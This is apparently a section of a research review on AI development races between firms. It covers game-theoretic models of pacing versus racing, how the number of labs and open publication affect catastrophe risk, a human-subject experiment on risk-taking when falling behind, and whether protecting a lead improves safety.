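*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models firms that can slow down, pause and restart. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the best AI is more capable than this knowledge can handle. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

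When the danger is low, firms that start even will race. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but always racing is not. In between, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A leader may also hold back until its follower catches up, and then the two pace together. In doing so, the leader gives up the lead that spending on protection is meant to preserve.

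Pacing is harder to sustain if rivals see a new capability only when its developer releases it. Suppose firms release a capability six months after developing it, and safety knowledge advances at half of top speed. A firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of top-speed work before its rival can react. The next table shows the longest release delay at which firms can sustain pacing, assuming that progress affects profits as in the previous example, the interest rate is 30 percent, and the hazard rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety knowledge.

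| Hazard rate when AI is ahead of safety knowledge | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5% a year | Pacing is impossible |
| 13% a year | 3 months |
| 15% a year | 14 months |
| 20% a year | 4.5 years |
| 25% a year or more | Any delay |

When the danger is moderate, firms can therefore gain by promising to reveal progress before release, for instance by giving an outside evaluator such as METR permanent access to their internal models. The evaluator would need to report how capable those models are, but not how the firm built them.

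### More rivals and bigger prizes

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed, and artificial general intelligence is more likely to bring disaster when it arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects that reaching the goal would leave it worse off. In this model, mergers sometimes improve welfare. By that reasoning, protection against imitation might reduce the danger if it drove followers out, but the model's firms don't choose how much to spend on it.

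In Gan's model of laboratories racing for a commercial prize, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning by 2.5. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable, while the share used for safety research stays at 5 percent.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Time to AI that surpasses human scientists | Risk of catastrophe |
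|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Under the common rule, which serves the laboratories' joint interest, they accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of at least 8.3 points, because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds and because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

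The 75 percent risk and the 18 months are assumptions that Gan takes from a published scenario, so the comparison between the race and the common rule matters more than the exact figures. If the risk in a race is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to 4 percent. Gan also holds each laboratory's research share constant, so no laboratory can slow down after gaining a lead.

If one laboratory slows down alone, the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that applies to all of them. When one laboratory cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls only to 57 percent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because it requires safety controls and audits but does not limit speed.

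Gan's result on open source seems to contradict Bostrom's warning. If every laboratory publishes each finding immediately, none can get ahead, so working faster no longer helps a laboratory win the prize. Each laboratory's research also advances all of them equally, so each takes full account of the danger it adds. They all slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan notes that real publication is slower and less complete, so some competition remains.

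The two arguments are compatible if copying has different effects at different speeds. Partial copying keeps rivals close but leaves something to win, the situation that worries Bostrom, while instant and complete copying leaves nothing to win. No model covers the whole range, but the step-by-step model has a similar pattern, with innovation fastest at an intermediate imitation rate.

### An experiment on falling behind

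Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs online. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

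A player who won or tied could still lose everything if they had made unsafe choices. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafely, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. In the 90 percent version, a winner who had chosen unsafely in a third of the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis.

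In that analysis, the rival's last move was the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice. For a player who was level and had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely significant, and not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. After a player had chosen unsafely against a safe rival, the estimates suggest a slight opposite effect, in which players who were further ahead were more likely to choose unsafely again.

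The experiment also had no shared disaster, since an unsafe choice could hurt only the player who made it. It shows that people match a rival's risk-taking and may take more risks when behind, but not how a company would act if its shortcuts could ruin everyone, or if it had fallen behind because it could no longer copy its rivals.

### Does protecting a lead make the race safer?

The best argument for protection is that a longer lead gives the leader time to be careful. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a wider capability gap leads to more safety. But capabilities in that model are fixed, so it is an inference that investing to reduce imitation would have the same effect. The leader must also choose to use its lead for safety, and a developer that expects a commercial prize for arriving early, as in Gan's model, may use it to get further ahead instead.

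Protection also changes how fast the best technology advances. The following rough calculation is not from any of these papers, and it uses the earlier example of a leader that pays to slow imitation. Suppose each step forward by the best technology carries a 5 percent risk of disaster, which the firms ignore.

| | Risk over ten years without protection | Risk over ten years with protection |
|---|---|---|
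| Copying is moderately easy (H = 1, k = 1) | 26% | 20% |
| Copying is very easy (H = 5, k = 0.02) | 14% | 19% |

As before, protection slows progress in the first case and speeds it up in the second. But slower progress just postpones the same steps, so it reduces the total danger only if people use the extra time to make them safer.

The main argument against protection is that secrecy prevents rivals from seeing when one of them is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh's models partly support this, since rivals that learn too late that another has stopped or secretly sped up may be unable to slow down together. But Armstrong and colleagues find that information can increase the danger. The results differ partly because Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is and choose their safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival is holding back and can respond by doing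 the same.

Mutual restraint requires developers to be open about their progress, which can conflict with keeping their methods secret to protect a lead. In principle, a developer could let an inspector confirm that it has paused without revealing its training methods. In practice, evidence about internal research may also help rivals, as Anthropic's removal of details from METR's published assessment suggests. AI leaders' other defences, such as screening accounts and hiding a model's reasoning, limit what rivals learn about methods but don't necessarily hide whether a developer has slowed down. Bostrom adds that openness about safety methods is probably beneficial, so a leader could share those while protecting its other methods.

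The claim that protection pushes followers to cut corners has the weakest support. In the earlier example, a follower that can copy less does more research of its own, but that model has no safety choice. The experiment suggests that some people take more risks when they fall behind, but its players could not copy each other. Combining these results gives a reasonable guess about AI developers, but no model or experiment has tested it. A follower might instead give up, as in the patent races with a minimum research cost, in which case it would add no danger of its own.
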